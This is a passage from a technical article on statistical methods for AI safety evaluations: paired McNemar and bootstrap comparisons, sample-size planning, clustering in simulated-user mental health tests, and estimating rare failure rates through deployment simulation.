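B improved on 14 prompts and got worse on 8, for a net gain of six prompts, or three points.

The unpaired standard error is $\sqrt{(0.79 \times 0.21 + 0.82 \times 0.18)/200}$, or 4.0 points, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from −4.8 to +10.8 points. In the paired version, 22 of the 200 differences are 1 or −1 and the rest are zero, so the average squared difference is 0.11. Subtracting the square of the average difference ($0.03^2$) gives a variance of 0.109 and a standard error of 2.3 points, which narrows the interval to −1.6 to +7.6 points. The correlation between the two models' scores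 is about 0.65.

For pass/fail results, the standard significance test is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the 178 prompts on which the models got the same verdict, because those don't favour either model. If the models were equally safe, each of the 22 changed verdicts would be as likely to be an improvement as a decline, like a fair coin toss. So the question is how often 22 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 8. The exact answer comes from counting the ways to get eight or fewer heads, then doubling for the two directions:

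$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{22}{0} + \binom{22}{1} + \dots + \binom{22}{8}}{2^{22}} = 2 \times \frac{600{,}370}{4{,}194{,}304} \approx 0.29$$

If nothing had changed, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time, so the test gives no good reason to believe that B is safer. It also doesn't show that the models are equal, because the paired interval includes both a small decline and a seven-point improvement. The 22 changed verdicts aren't a sign that the new model behaves differently either, because the 80% model in the previous section would change about 20 verdicts between two runs.

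The exact test is more cautious than necessary. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often several versions of the test raise a false alarm in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. A test at the 5% level should raise one at most 5% of the time. The exact version's false alarm rate averaged 2% and never reached 4%, so it misses real differences that a better calibrated test would catch. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's p-value. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5%.

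In the worked example, the mid-p value is $0.286 - 0.076 = 0.21$, which leads to the same conclusion. The choice between the exact and mid-p versions can matter in closer cases. Fagerland and colleagues describe a study of 161 cancer patients that also had 22 changes, split 16 to 6. The exact p-value was 0.053 and the mid-p value was 0.035. The harassment test would have given the same two p-values if B had improved on 16 prompts and declined on 6. The tester should therefore choose the version before seeing the results. The two versions differ less in larger tests. With 500 prompts, Kotawala found that the exact test detected a real difference about 76% of the time, compared with 79% for the mid-p version.

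### Several runs per prompt

With several answers per prompt, the results are no longer simple passes and fails, so McNemar's test doesn't apply directly. The tester can use a bootstrap instead:

1. For each prompt, compute the share of safe answers from A and the share from B, and subtract to get one difference per prompt.
2. Draw 200 prompts at random from the 200, allowing repeats, and average their differences.
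3. Do this 10,000 times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the 10,000 averages as the 95% interval. If zero is outside it, the gap is significant at the 5% level.

Step 2 should draw whole prompts, because drawing individual answers would repeat the pooling mistake from the previous section. Redrawing the answers as well is unnecessary, because the differences between prompts already contain the run-to-run noise that remains after averaging. A tester who only cares about these particular 200 prompts should instead keep the prompts fixed and redraw the answers.

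Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple cases, since dividing the standard deviation of the 200 differences by $\sqrt{200}$ gives nearly the same answer. Wang shows that the bootstrap, the sign test (the same coin-toss calculation as McNemar's) and the direct formula agree closely on pass/fail results. The bootstrap is most useful for more complicated designs, such as those where prompts come in related groups.

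In his sample-size calculations, Miller splits the variance of the differences into parts:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + W_A/K_A + W_B/K_B}{n}}$$

$K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of runs, $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the within-prompt variances from the previous section, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the true difference between the models varies across prompts. For example, if B is three points safer on every prompt, $\omega^2$ is zero.

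Suppose both models in the worked example have a within-prompt variance of 0.05. With one run each, that accounts for 0.10 of the total of 0.109, leaving 0.009 for $\omega^2$. Nearly all the noise in the comparison comes from random answers, which repeated runs can average out. With five runs of each model, the standard error falls from 2.3 points to 1.2. If the gap were still three points, its 95% interval would run from about 0.6 to 5.4 and the improvement would be significant. But the gap might well shrink with more runs, since three points could easily have come from noise in the original run.

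Wang calculated how the two techniques combine on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. With one run per model and an unpaired test, the models would need to differ by 11 points for a significant result. Either pairing or averaging over many runs, used alone, reduces that to 8 points. Using both reduces it to between 2 and 4 points, because they remove different noise.

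Wang also reanalysed two training runs that started from the same model, using 500 software engineering tasks. An unpaired bootstrap showed no meaningful difference between them. With a paired bootstrap, one led by 1.7 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance. When Wang averaged each task's results over five consecutive saved versions of each model, the lead was 3.5 standard errors. Like Wang's other results, these come from tests with correct answers, so pairing and averaging may help less with safety scores.

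### How many prompts the test needs

A significance test limits false alarms, but it doesn't say how likely the test is to catch a real difference. That probability is the test's power. Researchers usually aim for 80%, meaning that a real difference of a chosen size would produce a significant result four times out of five. At the 5% level, the number of prompts needed for 80% power is approximately

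$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \text{variance of the } D_i}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference that the tester wants to detect. For two pass/fail scores $p_A$ and $p_B$ with one answer per prompt, the variance is $p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B) - 2\rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$. The unpaired version leaves out the last term. For a model that starts at 80%:

| Real drop | Unpaired, prompts per model | Paired, correlation 0.5 | Paired, correlation 0.65 |
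|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points (to 78%) | 6,510 | 3,260 | 2,280 |
| 5 points (to 75%) | 1,090 | 550 | 380 |
| 10 points (to 70%) | 290 | 150 | 100 |

With 200 prompts, a tester who pairs the results can detect a ten-point drop. A five-point drop would reach significance only about half the time, even at a correlation of 0.65. Detecting a two-point drop takes thousands of prompts or many repeated runs.

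The formula seems to work on real data. Kotawala used it to calculate the required number of questions for three pairs of models, then repeatedly drew that many from the full tests. McNemar's test gave a significant result in 80% to 83% of the draws. When Kotawala applied the 80% standard to the 40 comparisons, 11 fell short. Every pair of models more than five points apart passed. All seven pairs within two points of each other fell short, although one of the tests had over 10,000 questions.

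In a similar example, Miller finds that 969 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference, and he suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. But his example assumes graded scores with no run-to-run noise. With a single pass/fail answer per question, a drop from 80% to 77% and a correlation of 0.5, the test needs about 1,470 questions.

Nobody knows the correlation before the test, but a tester can estimate it from an earlier pair of releases. An error of 0.1 usually isn't serious. When Kotawala shifted the correlations by that much, the verdict changed for only 3 of the 40 pairs. Kotawala also warns about a shortcut that takes a formula with only one model's variance and multiplies the result by $1-\rho$, which gives about half the correct number of prompts. For scores of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 prompts instead of the correct 1,028.

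The tester should choose $\delta$ before the test, based on how large a drop would matter. Calculating power afterwards from the observed gap gives no information beyond the p-value. For example, a result exactly at the 5% threshold always has a calculated power of about 50%, whatever the test.

### More prompts or more runs?

A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between new prompts and repeated runs of the old ones. If each model can give 1,000 answers in total, then $n = 1{,}000/K$, and the paired formula becomes

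$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{K\omega^2 + W_A + W_B}{1{,}000}}$$

Only the first term depends on K, so more prompts are at least as good as more repeats, as they were for a single score. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different kind of estimate whose variance splits the same way. How much precision is lost by adding repeats instead of prompts depends on how similar the models are. The table shows the smallest difference, in points, that the test would detect with 80% power for the similar models from the worked example ($\omega^2 = 0.009$) and for two models whose strengths differ more from prompt to prompt ($\omega^2 = 0.06$). Both cases use a within-prompt variance of 0.05 per model.

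| Design | Similar models | Less similar models |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1 run | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 200 prompts, 5 runs | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| 100 prompts, 10 runs | 3.9 | 7.4 |
| 50 prompts, 20 runs | 4.7 | 10.1 |

For two similar models, 200 prompts with five runs are almost as good as 1,000 different prompts, which is useful when good prompts are expensive. The previous section gave a formula for the best number of runs when prompts cost more than answers. It also works for a paired comparison of two equally noisy models if $\omega^2$ replaces the between-prompt variance:

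$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{W}{\omega^2} \times \frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

If a new prompt costs 20 times as much as one graded answer, the best choice is about 10 runs of each prompt for the similar models and about 4 for the less similar models. For estimating a single model's score, the best choice was 3.

Running each prompt once also leaves the run-to-run noise unmeasured, so the tester can't use the formula above to plan the next test. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, suggest a compromise for estimating a model's average over a fixed set of planned runs. With 880 tasks and a budget of 1,100 answers, they run every task once and repeat a random 220. On a coding test, this gave narrower intervals than choosing runs at random from the whole plan for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction in width of 31%.

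The budget also has to cover graders and prompt wording. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared ways to use a fixed number of model calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the calls on more questions and, once those ran out, on different prompt wordings. He also studied 141 answers from AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, each graded by several language models. Variation between repeats of the same call accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance of the average score, while the choice of grader and its interaction with particular answers accounted for about 60%. Both models in a comparison therefore need the same grader, and a tester with money left over may learn more from a second grader than from another run.

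### Software and reporting

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library, released in July 2026, that saves testers from writing this code themselves. The library takes a table with one row per answer and columns for the prompt, the model and the score. One function call returns the gap, its 95% interval, a p-value and the number of prompts. The library can also read results directly from two common testing tools, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM. Other functions calculate power, resample whole groups of related answers and correct for testing many models at once.

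All the methods in evalci are decades old, as Chandrahas says. The library adds an implementation that he has checked against statsmodels, an established statistics package, and against exact calculations for small samples. By default, its McNemar's test uses the exact version when fewer than 25 verdicts changed and a version with a "continuity correction" otherwise. Fagerland and colleagues advise against both because they are too cautious about declaring a difference, which in a safety test means missing some real declines. The library's permutation test, which randomly flips the sign of each prompt's difference, has the same problem when the results are single passes and fails, because it then amounts to the exact test. The standard power calculation is unpaired, and a tester has to choose the simulation option to include a correlation.

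Miller's five recommendations cover what a tester should do with any such tool:

- Report a standard error with every score.
- Adjust it when questions come in related groups, such as several messages from one conversation.
- Reduce noise by taking several answers per question, or by using the model's probabilities directly where the answer is a single token.
- Compare models by their differences on each question.
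- Calculate power to check that the test can detect the difference of interest.

He advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. He also suggests publishing the number of questions, the paired difference with its standard error, and the correlation between the models, so that readers can check the comparison.

Without those figures, an outsider has to use the unpaired formula. Chandrahas had only the averages when he reanalysed nine models' published scores on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, so he ran unpaired tests and corrected for all 36 possible comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant, though each would have been without the correction, with p-values between about 0.02 and 0.03. He notes that a paired test on the individual answers would probably have been more powerful, so three is an upper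 limit on the number of gaps that could be noise by this standard.

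## Mental health tests with simulated users

The paired methods in the previous section need both models to answer the same prompts. In March 2026, OpenAI replaced its fixed-prompt tests for mental health and emotional reliance with tests in which another language model plays the user and responds to what the tested model writes (*GPT-5.3 Instant System Card*, 2026). No two models get the same conversation, and one model is unlikely to get the same conversation twice. OpenAI also added a simulated-user test for self-harm, but kept the fixed-prompt test and marked it "standard" in its tables.

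### Why OpenAI changed the test

OpenAI gave two reasons for testing with simulated users. Its earlier tests had become saturated in some of these areas, and a fixed dialogue checks only one reply, so it can miss problems that emerge over a long exchange. In the fixed test, the new model answers at the end of a conversation between a user and older models. If it had replied earlier, it might have steered the conversation elsewhere or made it worse.

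Researchers outside OpenAI make similar arguments. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) point out that users may mention suicidal thoughts only in passing and after many turns, and that a reply that is harmless once can be harmful when repeated. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) add that a test of single replies can't detect a chatbot that gradually encourages dependence.

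A test of this kind usually runs as follows:

1. The tester writes a scenario that says who the user is, what they believe and what they want from the chatbot.
2. A language model, the simulator, takes on that role and writes the first message.
3. The model under test replies.
4. The simulator reads the reply and writes the next message, often pushing harder.
5. The two continue until they reach a turn limit or the simulated user leaves.
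6. The grader judges the replies.

OpenAI calls its simulated users "realistic, yet adversarial", so they presumably try to draw out bad replies. OpenAI doesn't say in its cards which model plays the user, how many conversations there are or how long they last.

### Where the extra noise comes from

In a simulated-user test, the user's messages, the model's answers and the grader's verdicts all vary between runs, and the differences build on each other. Suppose two runs begin with the same message, in which a simulated user writes that she has barely slept for four days and has a plan that will change the world. In one run the model asks about the lack of sleep, and she mentions that her sister is worried. In the other it asks about the plan, and she spends the next ten messages describing it. The second conversation gives the model many more chances to encourage a manic episode.

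Suppose 90% of a model's conversations go well, with 1% of replies breaking the policy, and 10% go badly, with 40% of replies breaking it. Its long-run score, the share of replies that follow the policy, is 95.1%. In a test with 50 conversations, about five should go badly, but three or seven would not be unusual. The score would be about 96.7% with three bad conversations and 93.5% with seven. Two runs of the same model can therefore differ by three points because of a few conversations.

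The choice of simulator affects how high a score is as well as how noisy it is. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) compared GPT-4o with UserLM-8b, a model made to imitate users, running ten conversations per task with each. The UserLM-8b conversations differed more from one another, and the assistant did worse in them. A simulator can also act out of character. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models detailed personal profiles and checked whether their choices fitted a trait that the task never mentioned, such as being vegan when ordering dinner. The best of 20 model configurations passed 84.7% of the tasks.

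But some simulated users answer very consistently. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had models play patients and answer a standard questionnaire in 50 separate conversations. For five of the six models, the scores typically varied by only 2–4% of their average, and 30% of the combinations of question and test condition got exactly the same score all 50 times. Open-ended chats are probably noisier, because a questionnaire leaves little room for a conversation to wander. A simulator that always gives the same answers also represents few of the people who might have the condition it simulates.

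As in a fixed test, regrading saved transcripts isolates the grader's noise. The model's noise and the simulated user's noise are much harder to separate because each message depends on the one before. The practical way to measure the combined noise is a null comparison with new conversations in each run.

### Replies or conversations?

OpenAI probably grades every assistant reply in these tests, not only the last one, and reports the percentage that pass. It says the tests check whether "any assistant response violates policy", which might suggest that one bad reply fails the whole conversation, but it defines the published score as the share of assistant messages that don't violate policy.

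The two ways of counting can give very different results. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 Thinking a mental health score of 0.985, so 1.5% of its replies failed. If each conversation had 20 replies, the share of conversations with at least one failure could range from 1.5%, if every reply in those conversations failed, to 30%, if each failure was in a different conversation. Someone in a crisis has a whole conversation with the chatbot, so the share of conversations is arguably closer to what matters, but it can't be calculated from the published score.

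The reply count also makes a test look larger than it is. Replies in one conversation share a user, a scenario and a history, so a conversation that has gone wrong will often produce several bad replies. Let $r$ be the correlation between the verdicts on any two replies in the same conversation. It is also called the intraclass correlation, and it equals the share of the total variance that lies between conversations. If each verdict has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $m$ replies from one conversation has variance

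$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,[1 + (m-1)r]$$

The term in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance. Survey researchers developed it for interviews with people from the same neighbourhoods. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Kish's work of 1965. Dividing the number of replies by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent replies that would provide the same amount of information.

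With 50 conversations of 20 replies and $r = 0.3$, the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.3 = 6.7$. The 1,000 replies give about as much information as 149 independent ones, and the standard error is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{6.7}$, or about 2.6. For the model with good and bad conversations, $r$ is 0.29 and the standard error is about 1.8 points. A tester who treated the replies as independent would calculate 0.7 points.

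| Correlation within a conversation | Design effect | What 1,000 replies are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 0.03 | 1.6 | 637 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 345 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 149 |
| 0.6 | 12.4 | 81 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 50 |

Longer conversations make scores only slightly more precise. Doubling their length to 40 replies raises the effective sample size from 149 to 157, while doubling the number of conversations raises it to 299. Longer conversations may still be worth running because some failures only appear late.

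The right value of $r$ for OpenAI's tests is unknown, and values measured elsewhere vary widely. *GEMCo* (2026), which labelled passages in counselling conversations under three schemes, found correlations of only 0.03 to 0.04. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when chatbots mention individual people, asked 120 questions 20 times each and found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same question. Its 2,400 answers therefore carried only as much information as 407 independent ones. Policy failures probably cluster more than counselling labels do, because one bad reply can make the next more likely, but testers should measure the correlation rather than assume it.

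The formula also treats all pairs of replies in a conversation as equally correlated, including the first and the last. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) uses a correction from climate science in which the correlation shrinks as replies get further apart. If neighbouring replies have a correlation of 0.3, that correction makes 1,000 replies equivalent to about 538 independent ones. Which estimate is more accurate depends on whether conversations that go wrong tend to recover.

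Schessl tested 66 turn-by-turn measures on 202 real conversations for relationships with labels such as manipulation. Of the 81 relationships that were significant when he pooled all the turns, 34 (42%) were no longer significant once he accounted for the clustering of turns. The conversations came from only five German-speaking users, so the 42% may not apply elsewhere. He also surveyed about 30 recent papers that calculated statistics on individual turns and found that 26 did not correct for clustering.

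### How to analyse a simulated-user test

For a single model's score, Miller gives a formula that doesn't need a value for $r$. With pass/fail verdicts, it is practically the same as comparing the number of replies that pass in each conversation with the number that the overall score predicts. Let $x_c$ be the number of passing replies in conversation $c$, $m_c$ the number of replies in it, $q$ the overall score and $n$ the total number of replies:

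$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c (x_c - m_c\,q)^2}$$

If bad replies tend to cluster in the same conversations, some conversations have far fewer than predicted and the standard error grows. A bootstrap that resamples whole conversations also accounts for this clustering, and it preserves whatever correlation exists within them. The design effect is better suited to planning a test than to analysing it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that using an effective sample size in the usual formulas for proportions is only a rough approximation.

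Comparing two models takes more care. The seventh reply from model A has no counterpart in model B's conversation, because the users had said different things by then. What the models can share is the scenario, so the tester should pair them on that:

1. Give both models the same scenarios and personas, with the same simulator, turn limit and grader.
2. Run each scenario several times per model, with a newly sampled simulated user each time.
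3. Score each conversation twice: by the share of replies that pass, and by whether all of them pass.
4. Apply the previous section's bootstrap to the difference between the models on each scenario, redrawing whole scenarios with all their conversations.

Step 3 scores each conversation separately because pooling the replies gives more weight to longer conversations. If simulated users can leave when they get frustrated, conversations where the model drives them away early would count less under pooling.

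Applying a design effect for the scenarios in addition to step 4 would be a mistake. *Who Gets Named* makes this point about its own data. When every model answers the same prompts, grouping the answers by prompt makes the comparison more precise, so the interval should narrow, but a design effect would widen it.

Pairing helps less here than on fixed prompts because the two models' conversations share only the scenario. The previous section's formula still applies, with scenarios in place of prompts and conversations in place of answers. Suppose a test has 100 scenarios, the tester scores each conversation as a pass or fail, and the within-scenario variance is 0.10 per model, twice that in the earlier example. If the models' true difference varies little between scenarios ($\omega^2 = 0.009$), two conversations per scenario give a standard error of 3.3 points, and the test could reliably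 detect only differences of about nine points or more. Ten conversations per scenario would lower that minimum to about five points.

OpenAI's system cards give little detail about its method. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) names an exact paired McNemar test for the fixed benchmarks. It reports that declines on the simulated-user test for emotional reliance were not statistically significant, but doesn't name the significance test used. If OpenAI treated the replies as independent, its standard error was probably too small, and a correct significance test would probably not have found the declines significant either. But a correct test would also have been less likely to detect a real decline.

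### VERA-MH, an open example

The published description of VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, includes details that OpenAI's cards leave out. Spring Health, a mental health company, developed the test with clinicians and published the code. Belli and colleagues describe the May 2026 version, which has 100 personas. Clinicians set the mix of suicide risk at 30% high, 30% medium, 30% low and 10% none, with the no-risk personas as a control group. Each persona also has an age, a history and a level of disclosure, meaning how openly the person talks about suicidal thoughts.

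Early simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely, so the developers told the simulator to write in the persona's style and to leave if the conversation stopped being useful. Many then left, apparently out of frustration. Each conversation lasts up to 30 turns.

The judge then answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, about whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them, pointed the user to human help, was supportive and was clear about the limits of AI. On each of these five dimensions, the chatbot gets one of four ratings: best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm or not relevant. The questions run from the most to the least severe failure, and the first "yes" determines the rating, so a developer can see which behaviour caused it. The ratings cover the whole conversation, which avoids the problem of counting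 replies.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked an earlier version with ten personas against human experts. Six licensed clinicians rated 90 conversations, three clinicians to each. The clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81, and the four judges tested ranged from 0.77 to 0.82. That is an improvement on the first version, which according to the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) had a judge more lenient than clinicians. The judges still missed between 15% and 23% of the ratings that the clinicians considered high potential for harm.

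Bentley and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole conversations. The 90 conversations used only ten personas, nine times each, so resampling whole personas would have been more cautious.

The evidence on reruns is incomplete. When each judge rated the same conversations five times, its agreement with itself was between 0.92 and 0.98, but this measures only the judge's noise. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations per persona and say they believe this is enough to handle the variation between conversations. They leave the evidence to a forthcoming paper on stability. They estimate that testing one company's model costs about $220, so a tester could afford to check by running the 100 personas several more times.

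They also describe the result as roughly 2,000 data points per chatbot, from 100 personas with two conversations each, and each conversation judged twice on five dimensions. These ratings come from only 200 conversations, so an interval that treats them as independent would be far too narrow.

The simulated users were the weakest part. Clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the risk level in the simulator's instructions 72% of the time, and most of the mismatches were conversations that seemed less risky than intended. Their ratings of how openly users disclosed their problems matched the instructions only 36.5% of the time. Clinicians found users too open about as often as too guarded, but these errors still blur the distinction between people who say what is wrong and those who hide it, and the second group is the hardest for a chatbot to help. Ratings of realistic communication also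 varied with the model playing the user, averaging 2.5 on a five-point scale for Claude Opus 4.1 and 3.2 for Gemini 3.

ImpactBench is a larger open test, with 48,540 simulated conversations across ten models and 809 measures of behaviour. It estimates how much the results would change with a different selection of measures, but keeps the saved conversations and verdicts fixed. Its intervals therefore leave out the variation that new simulated users would add.

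### Two tests under one name

GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.684 for mental health on OpenAI's fixed test and 0.753 on the simulated-user test. These scores are for nominally the same model, but the seven-point difference does not show that it improved, because the tests use different conversations and score different replies. The fixed test scores one reply at the end of a conversation that OpenAI chose because it was hard, whereas the simulated-user test scores all the replies, including early ones that may be easy to get right. This could explain why the score was higher on a test that OpenAI describes as more rigorous.

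There is no simple way to convert one score into the other. For self-harm, OpenAI published both scores for three models in its March 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking:

| Model | Fixed test | Simulated-user test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.928 | 0.904 | −2.4 points |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.953 | 0.955 | +0.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.987 | 0.977 | −1.0 points |

The differences vary by model, which suggests that the simulated-user test is not harder by a fixed amount. Some of the variation may be noise, but a correction based on GPT-5.1 Thinking would be wrong by more than two points for GPT-5.2 Thinking. For mental health, the difference for GPT-5.1 Thinking even has the opposite sign. A trend line for mental health or emotional reliance therefore has to restart in March 2026, and the only older models it can include are those that OpenAI retested with simulated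 users.

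## Rare failures in ordinary traffic

Prevalence is the share of ordinary conversation turns in which a failure occurs. Testers have to estimate it to learn how often ordinary users get bad replies, because hard prompts and simulated users don't show this. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and about 0.01% of all messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one such message, and the model may well handle it properly. Estimating prevalence therefore takes very large samples, and even those contain few failures.

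Grader mistakes also matter more when failures are rare. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A grader that wrongly flagged one acceptable reply in 10,000 would add ten false failures per 100,000 turns, several times the mental health failure rate that OpenAI published for GPT-5.4. False flags also make real changes look smaller. If a model's true failures fell from 20 to 10 per 100,000 and the grader added ten false ones each time, the measured rate would fall from 30 to 20, a drop of a third instead of a half.

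### Live A/B tests

In an A/B test, a company gives a new model to a random group of users while the others keep the old one, and compares how often each model fails. Unlike an offline test, this shows how real users react to the new model. OpenAI ran such tests before it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and warned that the results had "wide error bars" because failures were extremely rare and the tests were fairly small.

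The live results partly differed from the results on the hard prompts. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.883 for mental health on the Production Benchmarks, against 0.944 for the previous version, but did slightly better than that version in the live test, with low statistical confidence. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored a little lower than its predecessor on the hard prompts but did better in live use, with high confidence. These findings are compatible, since a model can get worse at very long, difficult conversations and better at common ones. OpenAI published no rates or intervals for the live tests, so readers can't judge how large the improvements were.

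The earlier sample-size formula shows why the error bars were wide. Each group would need about 940,000 turns to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5 to 2.5 failures per 100,000 turns at the 5% level. In practice, each would need more, because turns from the same user are not independent.

### Replaying past conversations

An A/B test also exposes users to a model whose failure rate nobody knows yet. OpenAI's alternative is deployment simulation, in which the new model answers the last turn of conversations that users have already had with the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

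1. Pick user messages at random from recent traffic. Keep the conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have a grader check each reply for every known category. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real traffic and compare.

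OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested a forecasting method on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 categories of misbehaviour, including harassment and mental health. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed the final forecasts after the release but before looking at the real failure rates. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were around ten times larger.

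The simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than the hard prompts did. Among disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right 12 times out of 13 and the hard prompts 7 times. All five disagreements favoured the simulation (exact p = 0.06). Three of the five concerned extremism, where no model had failed on the hard prompts, so those prompts could not predict a change.

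The simulation did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. In 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, its forecast was closer to the real rate than the previous model's rate was. For harassment, it forecast 36.5 failures per 100,000 turns, while the previous model's rate was 56.0 and the real rate was 63.4.

The method covers only one reply per conversation, so it can't show a model making things worse over many turns. But Williams and colleagues tried simulating more than one reply and found no meaningful improvement. They also left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data. Someone with an embarrassing or frightening problem might well choose a Temporary Chat, so mental health failures could be more common in the excluded traffic.

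### Half as many failures, but half of what?

In March 2026 OpenAI published a table of simulated results for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The model's estimated share of acceptable replies on mental health was 99.9973%, compared with 99.9946% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The failure rate had apparently halved, from 5.4 to 2.7 per 100,000 turns.

Whether to believe that depends on the number of failures behind each figure. If two models fail equally often and each answers the same number of conversations, any given failure is equally likely to have come from either one. Testing the difference is then the same coin-toss calculation as in McNemar's test. For a rate that appears to halve from 5.4 per 100,000:

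| Failures, older and newer model | Conversations per model | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 74,000 | 0.69 |
| 10 and 5 | 185,000 | 0.30 |
| 20 and 10 | 370,000 | 0.10 |
| 28 and 14 | 520,000 | 0.04 |

The difference between two models would reach significance at the 5% level at about 28 failures against 14, and collecting that many failures would take about half a million conversations per model.

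OpenAI did not publish the counts, but the percentages have enough decimals to suggest them. All 11 GPT-5.2 figures in the table fit a sample of about 55,400 conversations, and all 11 GPT-5.4 figures fit about 218,700. At those sample sizes, the mental health rates would mean 3 failures for GPT-5.2 and 6 for GPT-5.4. This is a guess, because much larger samples could produce the same rounded figures, but it would be a strange coincidence for every category to fit by chance. With 3 and 6 failures, the difference between the models has a p-value of about 0.4. If GPT-5.2 had really been as safe as GPT-5.4, it would still have produced three or more failures about one time in five.

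OpenAI said it used the estimates mainly to check for very large increases, which they can detect, and did not claim that mental health failures had halved. The failure rate did not halve after release, either. Williams and colleagues measured 3.5 mental health failures per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.2's real traffic and 5.2 in GPT-5.4's, while their revised simulation had forecast 3.1. The increase could also be noise. In samples of roughly 200,000 and 700,000 conversations, those rates represent about 7 and 36 failures, too few for the difference between the rates to come close to statistical significance.

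### How OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5

By July 2026 OpenAI had a more careful procedure, which it used for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models:

1. Take a uniform random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, leaving out those with images or other media.
2. Simulate GPT-5.6 Sol's deployment by having it write a new final reply to them.
3. Simulate GPT-5.5's deployment in the same way, even though its original replies are available.
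4. Label all the new replies automatically for disallowed content.
5. Compare the two sets of failures in each category with a two-sided Fisher exact test at the 0.1 level.

Because of step 3, any flaw in the simulation affects both models. These flaws can be large. In April, when OpenAI called the pipeline "still experimental", it put GPT-5.5's harassment rate at about 56 per 100,000 turns. In July it estimated 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and found no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so most of the sixfold gap must come from changes to the pipeline. The estimated rate of mental health failures rose from 2.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 in March to between 20 and 30 for the two models compared in July. A reader comparing figures across successive cards would see a large fall in harassment and a large rise in mental health failures, even if neither had happened.

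Fisher's test takes the total number of failures in the two samples and calculates how often a split at least as uneven as the observed one would occur if those failures had fallen at random among all the conversations. The two-sided version counts uneven splits in either direction. When failures are rare and the samples are the same size, the result is practically the same as if a coin toss had assigned each failure to one of the samples. OpenAI did not correct for testing several categories, so the risk of a false alarm somewhere in the table is higher than 10%.

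Two changes passed the test. Sexual content failures rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07%, and mental health failures fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. (The rounded rates alone would give a third.) OpenAI again printed no counts, but a formula in one of its footnotes shows roughly how many failures the mental health result needs. The formula gives the width of a funnel-shaped band, within which about 90% of differences would fall if the true rates were equal:

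$$\text{half-width} = \frac{1.645}{\ln 2 \times \sqrt{k}}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{1/k_1 + 1/k_2}$$

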